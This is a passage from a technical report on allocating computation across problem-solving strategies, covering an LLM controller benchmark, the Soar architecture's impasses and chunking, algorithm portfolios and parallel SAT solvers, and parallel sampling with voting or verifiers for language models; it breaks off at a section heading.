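Every stage can take several model calls, which count towards the same budget as the workers' calls. Dahal and colleagues compared the system with direct control, a simpler system that had the same workers and budget but chose each action in a single call after reading the full history. The budget was 100 calls per problem for the first three benchmarks in the table and 1,200 for ProgramBench, in which the system must rebuild a program from its documentation and behaviour.

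| Model | Olympiad-style proofs (direct / four-stage) | ARC-AGI-2 visual puzzles (direct / four-stage) | LongCoT-mini long reasoning (direct / four-stage) | ProgramBench (direct / four-stage) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.7 / 91.3 | 77.5 / 84.2 | 53.5 / 62.7 | 46.9 / 48.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 93.3 / 94.6 | 75.8 / 79.2 | 64.7 / 65.1 | 63.7 / 71.5 |
| Opus 4.8 | 78.0 / 80.2 | 77.5 / 80.0 | 65.3 / 66.5 | 65.3 / 67.2 |

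The four-stage controller had the higher score in all 12 comparisons. On ProgramBench, it also beat two commercial coding agents running on the same models, Codex with GPT-5.5 (58.0) and Claude Code with Opus 4.8 (65.5). Some gains are small. The proof benchmark has only 30 problems, so one proof that goes from no points to full marks adds 3.3 points, more than the gain for GPT-5.5 or Opus 4.8 on that benchmark.

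The gains also took more computing. On ProgramBench with GPT-5.5, direct control stopped after about 18% of its allowed calls, while the four-stage system used at least 89%. The extra 7.8 points took about five times as many calls. More calls alone don't explain the difference, since direct control with Opus 4.8 gained only 2.6 points when it went from 376 to 768 calls.

The controller's overhead is a burden when the budget is small. At 400 calls on ProgramBench, the four-stage system with Opus 4.8 scored 56.6, against 62.7 for direct control. Dahal and colleagues counted calls but did not compare tokens or running time, so their results don't show which system is better under a time limit.

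The stored results show where the improvement came from. A system succeeds only if it finds a correct answer and then submits it, so

P(success) = P(finds a correct answer) × P(submits it, given that it found one).

The four-stage controller mostly improved the first factor. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the share of proof problems with at least one correct stored proof rose by 20 percentage points. The effect on the final choice was mixed. The controller could judge answers much better than the workers judged their own. On the same proofs, its verdicts had an AUROC of 0.88, while the workers' confidence ratings had an AUROC of 0.55, little better than guessing.

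More checking sometimes hurt performance. On the chess problems in LongCoT-mini, the four-stage system did worse than direct control, and a first look at the records suggested that it had rejected correct answers after further checking. The experiments changed several things at once, including the stages, the short account and the access to stored results, so it is unclear which of these mattered.

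### The regress objection

A controller also needs time to decide how to think about a problem. Thorstad (2022), in *Two paradoxes of bounded rationality*, gives the example of someone deciding how much to save for retirement. Before choosing an amount, this person could choose how to deliberate about it. Before that, they could deliberate about how to make that choice, and so on without end.

Even the first of these extra levels can take considerable computation. Lin shows that deciding optimally when to plan takes appreciably more computation than solving the planning problem. Setting up that decision may even require running the planner to the end, which defeats the purpose. Conitzer and Sandholm, in *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems*, prove that dividing time among anytime algorithms that work on different problems is NP-complete. According to *Computing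 the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018), a perfect controller will often do worse than no controller, because it uses more computation to reach the same solution. A moderate amount of control can do better than either.

One reply is to stop the regress with a quick fixed rule. In the example with the old and new methods, the best testing policy gains 1.4 minutes over the one-step rule, so the solver should use the one-step rule if working out the best policy takes longer than that. The philosopher Jon Elster proposed deciding at some level to deliberate no further and settle for a satisfactory option. Thorstad objects that this doesn't end the regress, because someone still has to choose what counts as satisfactory, and nothing guarantees that acting without more thought will turn out well. The objection is logically correct, but in practice a designer can test whether a rule improves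 results once its own running time is counted, as Russell and Wefald did with Othello.

A second response is to learn the controller in advance. Callaway and colleagues use the fact that the improvement from a computation lies between the gain from deciding right after it and the gain from perfect information, both of which are easier to calculate. For the first test of the new method, these two gains are 5 and 15 minutes, and the actual gain under the best policy is 9 minutes. Callaway and colleagues estimate the value of a computation as a weighted mixture of such quantities minus a multiple of the cost, and search for the weights that work best in simulations.

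The learned controller was tested on a yes-or-no prediction for which the solver could gather up to 29 pieces of evidence. Its score was at most about 5% below the best possible and on average 20% better than the one-step rule's. Finding the weights took 500 rounds of 2,500 simulated decisions each. That much training is worthwhile only if the controller will face many similar decisions, and the weights may be wrong if the problems change.

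Russell and Subramanian argue in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* that the regress comes from trying to find the best deliberation for each separate decision. They say a designer should instead search once, before the agent has to act, for the best program that a given machine can run in a given environment, a standard they call bounded optimality. Such a program may contain a crude rule for when to stop, and the rule needs no further justification if no other program for that machine does better overall.

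Finding that program is a further problem, which Russell and Subramanian solve for a simple class of machines, with an automated mail-sorting facility as their example. For harder cases they propose a weaker standard and construct programs that meet it whatever the time limit. They call these programs "universal", a term borrowed from Luby, Sinclair and Zuckerman's work on restarts.

Thorstad's own answer is to judge each level separately. A person may face only two or three levels of decision, and the rational amount of deliberation at the twelfth is probably none. On this view, a sound choice of how to think can still lead to a wrong answer. When people hear that a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and that the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball, many conclude that the ball costs 10 cents, although the right answer is 5. Always checking such quick answers would prevent the mistake but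 take a lot of time, so even a good controller will allow some errors.

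## Soar: changing strategy when knowledge runs out

The controllers in the last section choose among strategies that someone has already built. Soar, which John Laird, Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom began developing in 1982, instead solves a problem one small step at a time. When it doesn't know which step to take, it treats that choice as a new problem and works on it in the same way.

Soar is an architecture, a set of memories and procedures that stay the same for every task. A programmer adds knowledge about a particular task as if-then rules. Early versions solved puzzles and did part of the work of a commercial program that configured computers. Later ones have controlled robots and taken part in computer games.

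### The decision cycle

Soar describes the current situation as a state and calls each possible step an operator, following Newell and Simon's idea of problem spaces. It works in cycles of five phases, as Laird (2022) explains in *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture*:

1. Input: Soar takes in new information from its sensors and long-term memories.
2. Elaboration: every rule that matches the state fires. Some rules draw conclusions about the state, some propose operators, and some express preferences among the proposed operators. This goes on until no new rule matches.
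3. Selection: a fixed procedure picks one operator on the basis of the preferences.
4. Application: the rules for that operator change the state.
5. Output: Soar sends any commands to the outside world.

In many rule-based programs, each rule is a possible action and the program picks one. In Soar, a rule only adds knowledge to the decision. It can make an operator a candidate, reject it, rank it above or below another, or mark it as the best or the worst. It can also mark operators as indifferent, in which case Soar picks one of them at random.

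Soar treats a choice as unimportant only if a rule marks it that way. If it has several candidates and no rule that compares them, it reaches an impasse instead of guessing.

### Impasses and substates

| Impasse | What triggers it |
|---|---|
| State no-change | No candidate operator is available |
| Operator tie | Several candidates remain, and the preferences don't settle which to take |
| Operator conflict | Preferences contradict each other, for example when one rule ranks A above B and another ranks B above A |
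| Constraint failure | Rules require two different operators, or both require and prohibit the same one |
| Operator no-change | The same operator is still selected in the next cycle, usually because no rule can carry it out |

Laird counts three types of impasse, treating tie and conflict as one, and the current Soar manual adds constraint failure to the selection procedure. An operator no-change impasse can be harmless, as when a robot is still driving across a room and only has to wait.

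Soar responds to an impasse by creating a substate, a new state linked to the one above it. There it proposes, selects and applies operators as usual, but with the goal of supplying the missing knowledge. If its knowledge runs out again, it creates another substate below the first.

As soon as Soar can make a decision in a higher state, it deletes all the substates below that state. The decision can become possible because a substate has produced a result or because the world has changed. In Laird's example, an agent is working out which block to add to a tower when a person takes away all the blocks but one. The agent stops deliberating and uses the remaining block.

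Substates also break a task into parts. Suppose a robot selects the operator "move block" but has no rule that carries it out directly. In the resulting substate, other rules propose picking the block up and putting it down. Picking it up leads to a further substate, with operators that move, open and close the gripper. Soar does not store these levels as a plan. If the robot had a rule that carried out "pick up" in one step, the lowest level would not appear.

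### A tie in the eight puzzle

*SOAR* (Newell, Rosenbloom and Laird, 1987) explains the process with the eight puzzle, in which eight numbered tiles slide around a three-by-three board with one gap.

```
Start        Goal
2 8 3        1 2 3
1 6 4        8 _ 4
7 _ 5        7 6 5
```

At the start, the 6 can slide down, the 5 left or the 7 right. If Soar has rules that propose the legal moves but none that compare them, it reaches a tie.

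In the substate, Soar creates an operator to evaluate each move. No rule can evaluate a move directly, so the first of these operators leads to an operator no-change impasse and a second substate. There Soar copies the board, slides the 6 down on the copy and scores the result. A move scores 1 if it puts a tile into its goal position, −1 if it takes one out and 0 otherwise. Moving the 6 scores 1, and moving the 5 or the 7 scores −1. Rules turn these scores into preferences, which break the tie. Soar then deletes the substates and slides the 6 down on the real board.

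Evaluating a single move this way takes six decision cycles. Adding a rule preferring any move that puts a tile into its goal position would let Soar choose to move the 6 tile immediately.

That rule doesn't help on the next board because no move puts a tile into place. Soar reaches a tie, looks one move ahead, and finds that sliding the 8 down and sliding the 1 right both score 0. It treats them as equal and picks one at random. Sliding the 8 down leads to the goal in three more moves. Sliding the 1 right makes the whole solution at least two moves longer, but looking only one move ahead with this score doesn't show the difference.

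Sometimes a single move doesn't produce a score. *Part V*, Soar's tutorial on planning and learning, uses a puzzle in which the goal is to leave exactly one gallon in a three-gallon jug with the help of a five-gallon jug. The shortest solution is to fill the small jug, pour it into the large one, fill the small jug again and pour until the large one is full. After the first move, Soar has neither succeeded nor failed, so it has to simulate a second move, reaches another tie and opens more substates. A rule counts any return to an earlier state as a failure, which stops the search from going in circles.

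Even when this search finds the solution, Soar uses it only to settle the most recent tie. It then deletes the substates and has to find the same solution again for each earlier choice.

Soar could also reach a tie over which move to evaluate first, then over how to settle that tie, and so on without end, which is the regress from the last section. Soar avoids it with a rule that marks the evaluation operators as indifferent, meaning any of them will do, so it picks one. In the 1987 version, this was one of 52 default rules that came with the system. Without them or other knowledge of the task, Soar could fall into an endless series of impasses.

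### Search methods without a menu

In the eight puzzle, Soar scored the possible moves and took the best one. This is hill climbing, but none of the rules mentions hill climbing. The behaviour follows from two pieces of knowledge, how to score a board and that higher scores are better. With different knowledge, Soar uses a different method:

| What Soar knows | How it behaves |
|---|---|
| Only how to recognise the goal | Depth-first search, a form of backtracking |
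| How to score states | Hill climbing |
| That an opponent makes every second move | Minimax, the standard way to look ahead in two-player games |
| Only one operator, which produces possible answers | Generate and test |

Newell and colleagues list about 30 methods they reproduced in Soar, a few of them for only one task. A programmer can change Soar's method by adding one or two rules, without rewriting a procedure.

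Soar's default rules from 1987 come close to being a set of meta-rules that pick a strategy for each type of impasse. Under these rules, Soar compares the alternatives after a tie or a conflict. If it can't apply an operator, it looks for a state where it could. In most other cases, it rejects the choice one level up and tries something else.

But the description is wrong in two ways. First, the type of impasse identifies which decision is stuck but doesn't determine how to settle it. A tie can lead to look-ahead, a comparison with a similar past case or a search of memory, depending on what Soar knows. The default rule for a tie ranks its own suggestion lowest, so any suggestion from task knowledge replaces it. Second, Soar has no separate controller. As Laird points out, it uses a single approach for both ordinary deliberation and reasoning about that deliberation, while some other architectures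 have a special module for the second.

Liu and Wang's label "hierarchical" therefore fits Soar only in a limited sense. Soar's states form a hierarchy, but every level works the same way, whereas in SOFAI the controller and the solvers are different components. Soar also does not estimate the value of a computation before starting it. It opens a substate at every impasse, even when the decision is trivial, unless a rule has already marked the choice as indifferent.

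### Chunking: turning a search into a rule

When a substate produces a result, a learning process called chunking can turn it into a new rule. Soar traces the result back through the rules that produced it and collects the higher-state facts that those rules tested. These facts become the conditions of the new rule, and the result becomes its action. In a similar situation later, the new rule fires and the impasse doesn't occur.

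After evaluating a move of the 6 tile in the eight puzzle, Soar learns a rule that gives a score of 1 to any move that puts a tile into its goal position. The rule doesn't mention the 6 because none of the rules used in the evaluation tested the tile's number. It also leaves out facts that Soar examined but that didn't affect the result.

On a longer eight puzzle, Soar examined 20 states without learning. With chunking, its learning mechanism, it examined 15, because rules learned from the early moves helped with later ones. On a second attempt at the same puzzle, it examined 10. After practicing on a different puzzle, it examined 16 on the original.

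Newell and colleagues also tested chunking on part of R1, the program that Digital Equipment Corporation used to configure its computers. The table gives the number of decision cycles for one small configuration task. The hand-written rules guide the choice of operators.

| Hand-written search rules | Without learning | First attempt with learning | Same task again |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,731 | 485 | 7 |
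| 2 | 243 | 111 | 7 |
| 10 | 150 | 90 | 7 |

The third column is the best guide to what chunking adds on a new problem. The last column mostly reflects memory, since Soar had already solved exactly this task. Hand-written rules were more efficient than learned ones. Ten of them cut the search from 1,731 cycles to 150, while Soar learned 59 rules on its first attempt and still needed 485. The learned rules were more specific, so each applied less often.

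A larger test used 15 typical computer orders and a version of the program that already contained more knowledge. Learning reduced the number of cycles by 14% on the first pass, mostly because of what Soar learned within each order. Rules from one order had little effect on the others. When Soar repeated the same 15 orders, it needed 49% fewer cycles than at the start, and 84% fewer after a second round of learning. Only a company that receives the same orders again would get most of this gain.

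All these figures are counts of cycles, and a cycle may take longer when there are more rules to match. In the larger test, the number of rules grew from 314 to 444. For the current version, Laird reports that creating the rules takes minimal extra work and that the gains are much greater than the overhead. AlphaZero instead stores the results of search by training a neural network on them.

### When learned rules do harm

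A learned rule can be too general. The Soar tutorial gives an example from the puzzle in which three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river without the cannibals ever outnumbering the missionaries on either bank. Soar simulates one missionary leaving a bank with two of each. This would leave one missionary with two cannibals, so Soar learns to reject any operator that moves one missionary from such a bank. But the rule also rejects moving one missionary and one cannibal together, which is safe and necessary for the solution. The program may then stop before solving the puzzle.

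The fault lies in the programmer's original rules. They never tested whether anyone else was in the boat, and chunking can only include conditions that some rule has tested. Once the programmer adds a test for how many kinds of passenger are moving, Soar learns the correct rule and solves the puzzle in the fewest possible moves.

Chunking can also make a rough heuristic permanent. In the same puzzle, Soar can score a state by how many people have crossed. This speeds up the search considerably without chunking but makes performance worse with it, because the score is sometimes wrong and Soar stores the wrong choices as rules. If Soar learns only from success and failure, its rules don't contain these errors. In the computer configuration tests, some overly general rules also sent the search down wrong paths, and Soar took time to recover.

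How the programmer describes a problem affects how widely the learned rules apply. In another eight-puzzle experiment, Soar learned 35 sequences of moves for putting the tiles into place one at a time. Storing these sequences took 112 rules when the programmers described the board as a grid of numbers, but only 61 when they described which cells were neighbours and where each tile belonged. With the second description, a sequence learned in one part of the board also worked when rotated or reflected.

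According to Laird, the current version of chunking creates rules that are correct relative to the reasoning in the substate. That doesn't help if the reasoning rests on a bad heuristic. Soar doesn't use chunking when a decision in the substate depended on numeric preferences, which it can adjust through rewards, because the decision might turn out differently next time.

### Acting in limited time

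Deliberating in a substate takes longer than firing a rule. Laird says that Soar can monitor the time it spends there and, if time is short, accept a suboptimal or even random choice. In a tie, for example, a rule could declare the remaining candidates indifferent after a certain number of cycles.

The programmer has to supply such a rule and choose the limit. Soar doesn't predict how long a substate will take or how much it will improve the decision. When an impasse ends, Soar keeps only the results the substate has already returned to the state above it and any rules learned from them, and deletes the rest of the search. It can't suspend a long look-ahead and resume it later, as some of the restart methods do.

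Soar therefore saves time mainly by practicing beforehand. On 1980s computers, a decision cycle took about a second, and Soar needed about 29 minutes for the configuration task with no hand-written search rules. After one practice run, the same task took seven cycles, or roughly seven seconds. Under a five-minute limit, Soar could have finished the task only after practice.

### Soar with language models

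Soar depends on rules that take experts a lot of work to write. Recent systems use language models to write the rules or to supply knowledge when Soar reaches an impasse.

In *NL2GenSym*, Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested the first approach by giving language models 100 water jug problems in ordinary text and having them write Soar rules for each. Soar runs the rules, a second model call reviews the record of the run and suggests changes, and the first model revises the rules. The system also keeps the best rules so far as examples. The comparison rules came from a person, or from a model that saw one example and received no feedback.

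| Source of the rules | Problems solved | Average decision cycles |
|---|---|---|
| Simple hand-written rules | 84% | 27,019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, one example | 55% | 20,344 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, full system | 86% | 14 |
| Qwen-Max, one example | 66% | 20,670 |
| Qwen-Max, full system | 91% | 16 |

The shortest possible solutions averaged about eight cycles. Without any example, the models produced no working rules. When Yuan and colleagues removed the feedback step that suggests changes, the success rate fell by 23 percentage points and the average number of cycles rose to more than 1,000 times the minimum.

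The hand-written rules were deliberately basic, so the results don't show how the models compare with a skilled Soar programmer. The cycle counts also leave out the time the models spent writing and revising rules. For a problem that Soar has to solve only once, writing the rules could take longer than the search they save.

*CogRec* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a language model during problem solving, in a system that recommends films and local businesses. When Soar reaches an impasse, the system describes the situation to the model DeepSeek-V3, including the user's tastes, the candidates and the reason for the impasse. In one example, one rule favours *Dune* for its genre and another favours *The Godfather* for its rating. The model picks a film and lists its reasons, and the system turns these into a permanent rule. Hu and colleagues report that the recommendations were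 more accurate than those of other systems on three public datasets.

This kind of learning is riskier than ordinary chunking, which traces the rules that actually produced a result. Here the system relies on the reasons the model gives, and any error in them becomes permanent. The new rules can also be too broad to prevent the next impasse. In another example, the model recommends *Blade Runner 2049* because the user likes cyberpunk, and Soar learns to propose any candidate in a genre the user likes. If the next list contains two cyberpunk films, Soar will propose both and may need to query the model again.

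In a third arrangement, Soar makes the decisions. In the robot system described in *Using Natural Language for Human-Robot Collaboration in the Real World* (2025), the Soar agent plans the actions and learns from instructions, while the language model's jobs include translating between ordinary speech and Soar's symbols.

Most language model agents don't use Soar. *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents* (Fan and Lan, 2026) compares ten older architectures with eight general frameworks for language agents and 42 more specialised systems. Many of the newer systems recover from failures or learn reusable skills, but none combines Soar's three steps of identifying the type of impasse, working on it in a separate substate, and storing the solution as a rule. Fan and Lan propose testing this combination in language agents but don't claim it would improve them.

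## Running strategies in parallel

When strategies take turns, the others wait while one runs. With several processors, they can run at the same time, and the search ends when one succeeds. Computer scientists call a set of different algorithms that run together or in turn on the same problem a portfolio, a term borrowed from finance. An investor who spreads money over several assets gives up the chance of putting everything into the best one in exchange for less risk.

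In *An Economics Approach to Hard Computational Problems*, Huberman, Lukose and Hogg (1997) applied this idea to algorithms, whose running times are also uncertain. They described a general method for combining existing algorithms into programs preferable to any of them alone, and tested it on an NP-complete problem.

A portfolio can help even on one processor. The strategy from the section on restarts takes either 1 or 1,000 seconds, with equal probability, so one run takes 500.5 seconds on average. If ten copies share the processor equally, the solver finishes within 10 seconds unless all ten are slow, which happens once in 1,024 attempts and takes 10,000 seconds. The average falls to about 20 seconds and the standard deviation from about 500 to about 310, but the worst case rises from 1,000 to 10,000 seconds.

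In the simplest parallel version, different solvers race on separate processors. Schreiber and Sanders (2024), in *MallobSat*, trace this approach to 2001 work by Carla Gomes and Bart Selman.

### The first of several runs to finish

Suppose m processors each run the same strategy, independently of one another, until one of them succeeds. If F(t) is the chance that a single run has finished by time t, the chance that the race is over by then is

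1 − (1 − F(t))ᵐ,

because the race continues only while all m runs do. The average length of the race is the area under the curve (1 − F(t))ᵐ. The speed-up is the average time on one processor divided by the average time on m, and it depends on how much the run time varies. The table shows it for ten processors.

| Run time of the strategy | Average on one processor (seconds) | Average on ten (seconds) | Speed-up |
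|---|---|---|---|
| Always 100 seconds | 100 | 100 | 1 |
| Equally likely to be anything from 10 to 20 seconds | 15 | 10.9 | 1.4 |
| 10 seconds of preparation, then an exponential search averaging 90 | 100 | 19 | 5.3 |
| Exponential, averaging 100 | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 or 1,000 seconds, equally likely | 500.5 | 2.0 | about 250 |

If every run takes the same time, extra processors only repeat the same work. If run times follow an exponential distribution, (1 − F(t))ᵐ is the curve for a strategy m times as fast, so the speed-up is exactly m. Preparation reduces the speed-up below m, because every run has to complete it. In the third row, the speed-up cannot exceed 10, however many processors are used.

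The speed-up in the last row is greater than the number of processors only because the single processor was using a poor method. Whenever m processors are more than m times as fast as one, the single processor could have done better by dividing its time among m copies, which would take m times as long as the race. Cire, Kadioglu and Sellmann (2014), in *Parallel Restarted Search*, note that early parallel search programs often showed such speed-ups, and that randomization and restarts have largely removed them by improving the sequential programs. In the example, one processor that restarts after every second needs 2 seconds on average. Ten processors that do the same need just over 1 second, so the speed-up over a good sequential method is about 2.

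Cire and colleagues also show how to run a restart schedule in parallel. With cutoffs of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, the last run can take up half of the total time. If each run has to stay on one processor, no number of processors can then give a speed-up of more than two. The 1, 1, 2 sequence is better suited to this. Before its first run of length 2ᵏ, it has already spent at least k × 2ᵏ on shorter runs, all of which can go to different processors. Each processor that becomes free simply takes the next cutoff in the sequence. If 2ᵏ is the longest run the search needs, the parallel time divided by the sequential time is at most

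1/p + 1/(k + 1)

on p processors. This approaches the ideal 1/p, but slowly. With ten processors and a longest run of 1,024 units, the formula guarantees a speed-up of only about 5. Cire and colleagues report near-linear speed-ups in practice. The method suits solvers that learn nothing from a failed run, since a run that depends on earlier ones has to wait for them.

### Three strategies on three processors

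On three processors, A, B and C from the earlier example can all start at once. A succeeds in 30% of cases, after 1 minute. In another 42%, A fails and B succeeds after 5 minutes. The remaining 28% have to wait 30 minutes for C. The average is

0.3 × 1 + 0.42 × 5 + 0.28 × 30 = 10.8 minutes.

The total work is 3 processor-minutes if A succeeds, 11 if B does, and 36 otherwise, which gives an average of 15.6.

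| Arrangement | Average wall-clock time (minutes) | Average total work (processor-minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| One processor, A, then B, then C | 12.9 | 12.9 |
| One processor, shared equally | 15.6 | 15.6 |
| Two processors, A and B together, then C | 12.2 | 13.2 |
| Three processors, all at once | 10.8 | 15.6 |

Three processors give a speed-up of only 1.2, because 8.4 of the 10.8 minutes come from the cases where only C can help, and C takes 30 minutes regardless of how many other processors are idle. The race saves 2.1 minutes and uses 2.7 extra processor-minutes, so it is worthwhile only if saving a minute of waiting is worth more than about 1.3 processor-minutes. Racing only A and B, then starting C if both fail, is a compromise that saves 0.7 minutes and uses 0.3 extra processor-minutes.

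The example allows each strategy only one run because it assumes a second run would give the same result. If A instead had an independent 30% chance of success on each run, one processor running A repeatedly would need 3.3 minutes on average, and three processors would need 1.5. B and C would then be of no use. A mixed portfolio is therefore most valuable when a strategy that has failed once is likely to fail again.

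### Sharing a processor or taking turns

Equal sharing takes 15.6 minutes on one processor, against 12.9 for the sequence. *Approximating the Discrete Resource Sharing Scheduling Problem* (Bougeret, Dutot and colleagues, 2009) reports that Sayag, Fine and Mansour proved a general version of this result in 2006. For every schedule that divides a processor among strategies in fixed shares, another schedule that switches between them takes less time on average, provided that switching itself takes no time.

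If a solver knows how long each strategy takes on a set of past problems, it can work out when strategies sharing a processor would solve each problem. Between one solution and the next, sharing gives every strategy a certain amount of time. The solver can instead give out the same amounts one strategy at a time, starting with the strategy that is about to succeed, which then succeeds sooner. By the end of the interval, every strategy has had as much time as it would have had under sharing, so no other problem is solved later.

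In the example, equal sharing lets A finish after 3 minutes, B after 11 and C after 36. If A runs alone first, it finishes after 1 minute. B and C then run for a minute each, after which B runs for its remaining four minutes and finishes after 7. These changes to the timing of A and B lower the average from 15.6 minutes to 13.3. Postponing all the work on C until B has finished gives the original sequence and lowers the average to 12.9.

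Streeter and Golovin's *An Online Algorithm for Maximizing Submodular Functions* measured the difference using recorded results from the 2007 competition for SAT solvers, programs that try to solve the true-or-false logic puzzles described earlier. The paper counted how many problems each arrangement would have solved within the competition's time limit.

| Arrangement | Industrial problems | Random problems | Hand-crafted problems |
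|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy switching schedule | 147 | 350 | 114 |
| Greedy schedule learned along the way | 149 | 347 | 107 |
| All solvers with equal shares | 132 | 302 | 95 |
| Best single solver | 139 | 257 | 98 |

Switching beat sharing in every category, and equal shares beat the best single solver only on random problems. Streeter and Golovin built the schedule in the first row with hindsight, from the same problems they tested it on. The schedule in the second row started with no data and improved after each problem, but it required data on how long every solver would have taken on the problems already attempted. Collecting that data would take a lot of extra computing, which the counts leave out.

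Sharing still has an advantage when the solver knows nothing about its strategies. If k strategies get equal shares, the solver takes at most k times as long as the fastest strategy would alone, whereas a sequence can get stuck on a strategy that never finishes. Bougeret and colleagues consider the memory needed for interrupted strategies prohibitive on a machine with many processors.

On such a machine, the argument for switching also assumes that each strategy runs proportionally faster with more processors, since the solver would give all of them to one strategy at a time. Many strategies don't, so it can be better to divide the processors among the strategies permanently. Bougeret and colleagues prove that finding the best division is NP-hard, but that giving each of k strategies the same number of processors takes at most k times as long as the best division in which every strategy has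 at least one processor. If the solver knows the best allocation for the g most useful strategies and divides the remaining processors equally among the others, the factor drops to k/(g + 1). With six strategies, knowing the best allocation for two of them reduces the factor from 6 to 2.

### Solvers that exchange what they learn

In a pure race, only the winning solver contributes to the answer, so, as Schreiber and Sanders point out, the portfolio solves each problem no faster than that solver would alone. The benefit is that nobody has to know in advance which solver will win. Schreiber and Sanders also cite an analysis of competition results from 2020 and 2021 in which even the best possible portfolios hardly improved beyond about 20 solvers.

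Another approach divides the problem so that each processor searches a different part of the possible answers. This has settled open questions in mathematics, but it depends on splitting the problem well, because a bad split can produce two parts that are each as hard as the whole.

The most successful general-purpose SAT solvers now share partial results between their parallel searches. A SAT problem is a list of clauses, conditions such as "x is true or y is false", and a solution has to satisfy all of them. When a search's guesses lead to a contradiction, it records a new clause that rules out the combination of guesses responsible. Other searches that receive this clause can avoid the same combination. Sharing every clause would overload the machines, so solvers share only the most promising ones, usually the shortest, because a short clause rules out more combinations.

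HordeSat, an earlier solver of this kind, had a median speed-up of 13 on 2,048 processor cores, an efficiency of 0.6%. Schreiber and Sanders rebuilt it as MallobSat and doubled the average speed-up. When they ran hundreds of identical copies of one solver, which differed only in when they received clauses from the others, the system still became faster with more cores. They conclude that exchanging clauses produces most of the gain and that running different solvers is useful but not essential.

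Preprocessing, which simplifies a formula before and during the search, clearly helps a single SAT solver but can slow down a parallel system. *Streamlining Distributed SAT Solver Design* (Schreiber, Rigi-Luperti and Biere, 2025) examines a system running on 768 cores, where every core repeated much the same simplification. Turning preprocessing off raised the share of time spent searching from 79% to 95%, and the system solved 12 more of 396 problems in five minutes. The problems that both versions solved took 3.7% less time on average. Preprocessing also made it harder for solvers to share clauses, because a solver that has eliminated a variable can't use clauses that mention it. About 22% of the solvers could accept fewer than half of the clauses they received. Preprocessing was still valuable for some problems, such as checking that two circuits are equivalent, where turning it off made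 the system about three times slower.

Their remedy was to let one core simplify the formula while the others search. *Mallob with Cascading Preprocessing in the SAT Competition 2026* (Schreiber, Rigi-Luperti and colleagues, 2026) describes the 2026 version, which chains several simplifying programs together. When one of them produces a simpler formula, a new search on that formula gradually takes over the processors from the old one. The longer the system has been running, the slower this transfer is. The design combines all three arrangements in this report, with the simplifiers running in sequence, the searches running in parallel, and a controller moving processors between searches.

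SAtRes' *Our FLoC 2026* (2026), a report by the research group that develops Mallob, gives the results of that year's SAT competition:

| Track | Cores | Time limit per problem (seconds) | Maximum total work (core-seconds) | Problems the winner solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main | 1 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 276 |
| Parallel | 32 | 1,000 | 32,000 | 300 |
| Cloud | 800 | 200 | 160,000 | 301 |

Mallob won the second track and was the only qualified entrant in the third. Its 800-core version solved one more problem than its 32-core version in a fifth of the time, but could use five times as many core-seconds. The second-placed solver in the parallel track solved 282 problems, only six more than the best sequential solver, although it could use over six times as many core-seconds.

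Schreiber and Sanders mention an argument that exchanging clauses cannot scale without limit. To prove that a formula has no solution, a solver has to derive clauses that build on one another. Adding processors does not speed up the longest chain of these clauses, because the solver has to derive them in order.

### Many answers to one question

SAT solvers can safely run in parallel, with the first answer accepted, because a computer can check that answer. SAT Competition's *Competition Tracks* requires main-track solvers to supply a certificate with every result, whether they found a solution or proved that there is none. Language models are easy to run in parallel, since the same question with different random choices produces different answers, but the system then has to choose among answers it can't be sure are correct.

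If each answer is right with probability p, the chance that at least one of m answers is right is 1 − (1 − p)ᵐ. With p at 10% and 16 answers, this is 81%. A system that recognised every right answer would reach that figure. Suppose instead that its check accepts 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, and that it returns one of the accepted answers at random. Right answers then make up

0.1 × 0.9 / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 1/3

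of the accepted ones, so the system is right at most a third of the time, even with a million answers. Beyond a certain point, a better check is worth more than more answers.

A system without a check can take a vote and return the most common answer. The outcome depends on which answer the model favours. Suppose there are only two possible answers to a question:

| Chance that a single answer is right | Vote among 5 | Vote among 25 |
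|---|---|---|
| 60% | 68% | 85% |
| 40% | 32% | 15% |

More votes show more clearly which answer the model favors, whether or not that answer is right. The 25 answers are sampled separately, but they come from the same model and share its misconceptions. If the wrong answers differ from one another, the right answer can win with 40% of the votes or less, which is one reason voting works better for numerical answers than for yes-or-no questions.

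Wang, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *On the Overscaling Curse of Parallel Thinking*, measured how many answers are useful by testing four small models on seven sets of questions, including maths competitions, science exams and web research. For each question, they estimated the accuracy with every number of answers up to 128, choosing the final answer in three ways: by vote, with a separate model that scores answers, and with an ideal judge that always recognises a right one. They then compared the best number of answers for each whole set with the best number for each question in it.

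In 79 of the 84 combinations, part of the budget was wasted, and in 78 the average question needed less than half of it. Some questions were always answered correctly or always incorrectly, so one answer was enough. On others, accuracy fell towards zero as the number of answers grew, as in the second row of the table above. Only a minority of questions needed large budgets, because the right answer emerged slowly. A system that gives every question the same budget has to give them all as much as that minority needs.

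Some of this waste is unavoidable because nobody knows beforehand which questions need many answers. Wang and colleagues trained a small predictor that uses the model's internal state, before it starts to answer, to set the number of answers for each question. This cut both running time and memory use by more than half, while accuracy changed by less than 2%.

Voting doesn't work for computer programs, because two correct programs can look entirely different. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking*, therefore trained a model to judge its own programs as well as write them. In each of 16 parallel threads, the model writes a program and then judges it several times. If all the verdicts are favourable, the thread stops. Otherwise the model revises the program using one of the unfavourable verdicts, for up to 16 rounds. At the end, the system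 returns the program with the most favourable verdicts.

On 456 hard problems from programming contests, the system solved as many as a perfect judge would have by picking the best of 16 single attempts. It also did better than GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting. But it used 7.6 million tokens per problem. Single attempts averaged roughly 70,000 to 100,000 tokens during training, so 16 of them would have used between 1.1 and 1.6 million. To make up for an imperfect judge, the system therefore used about five to seven times as many tokens as the 16 attempts would have. A mistaken verdict can also lead the model to spoil a correct program when revising it, so when two programs have equally good verdicts, the system prefers the one from the earlier round.

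### Stopping some answers early

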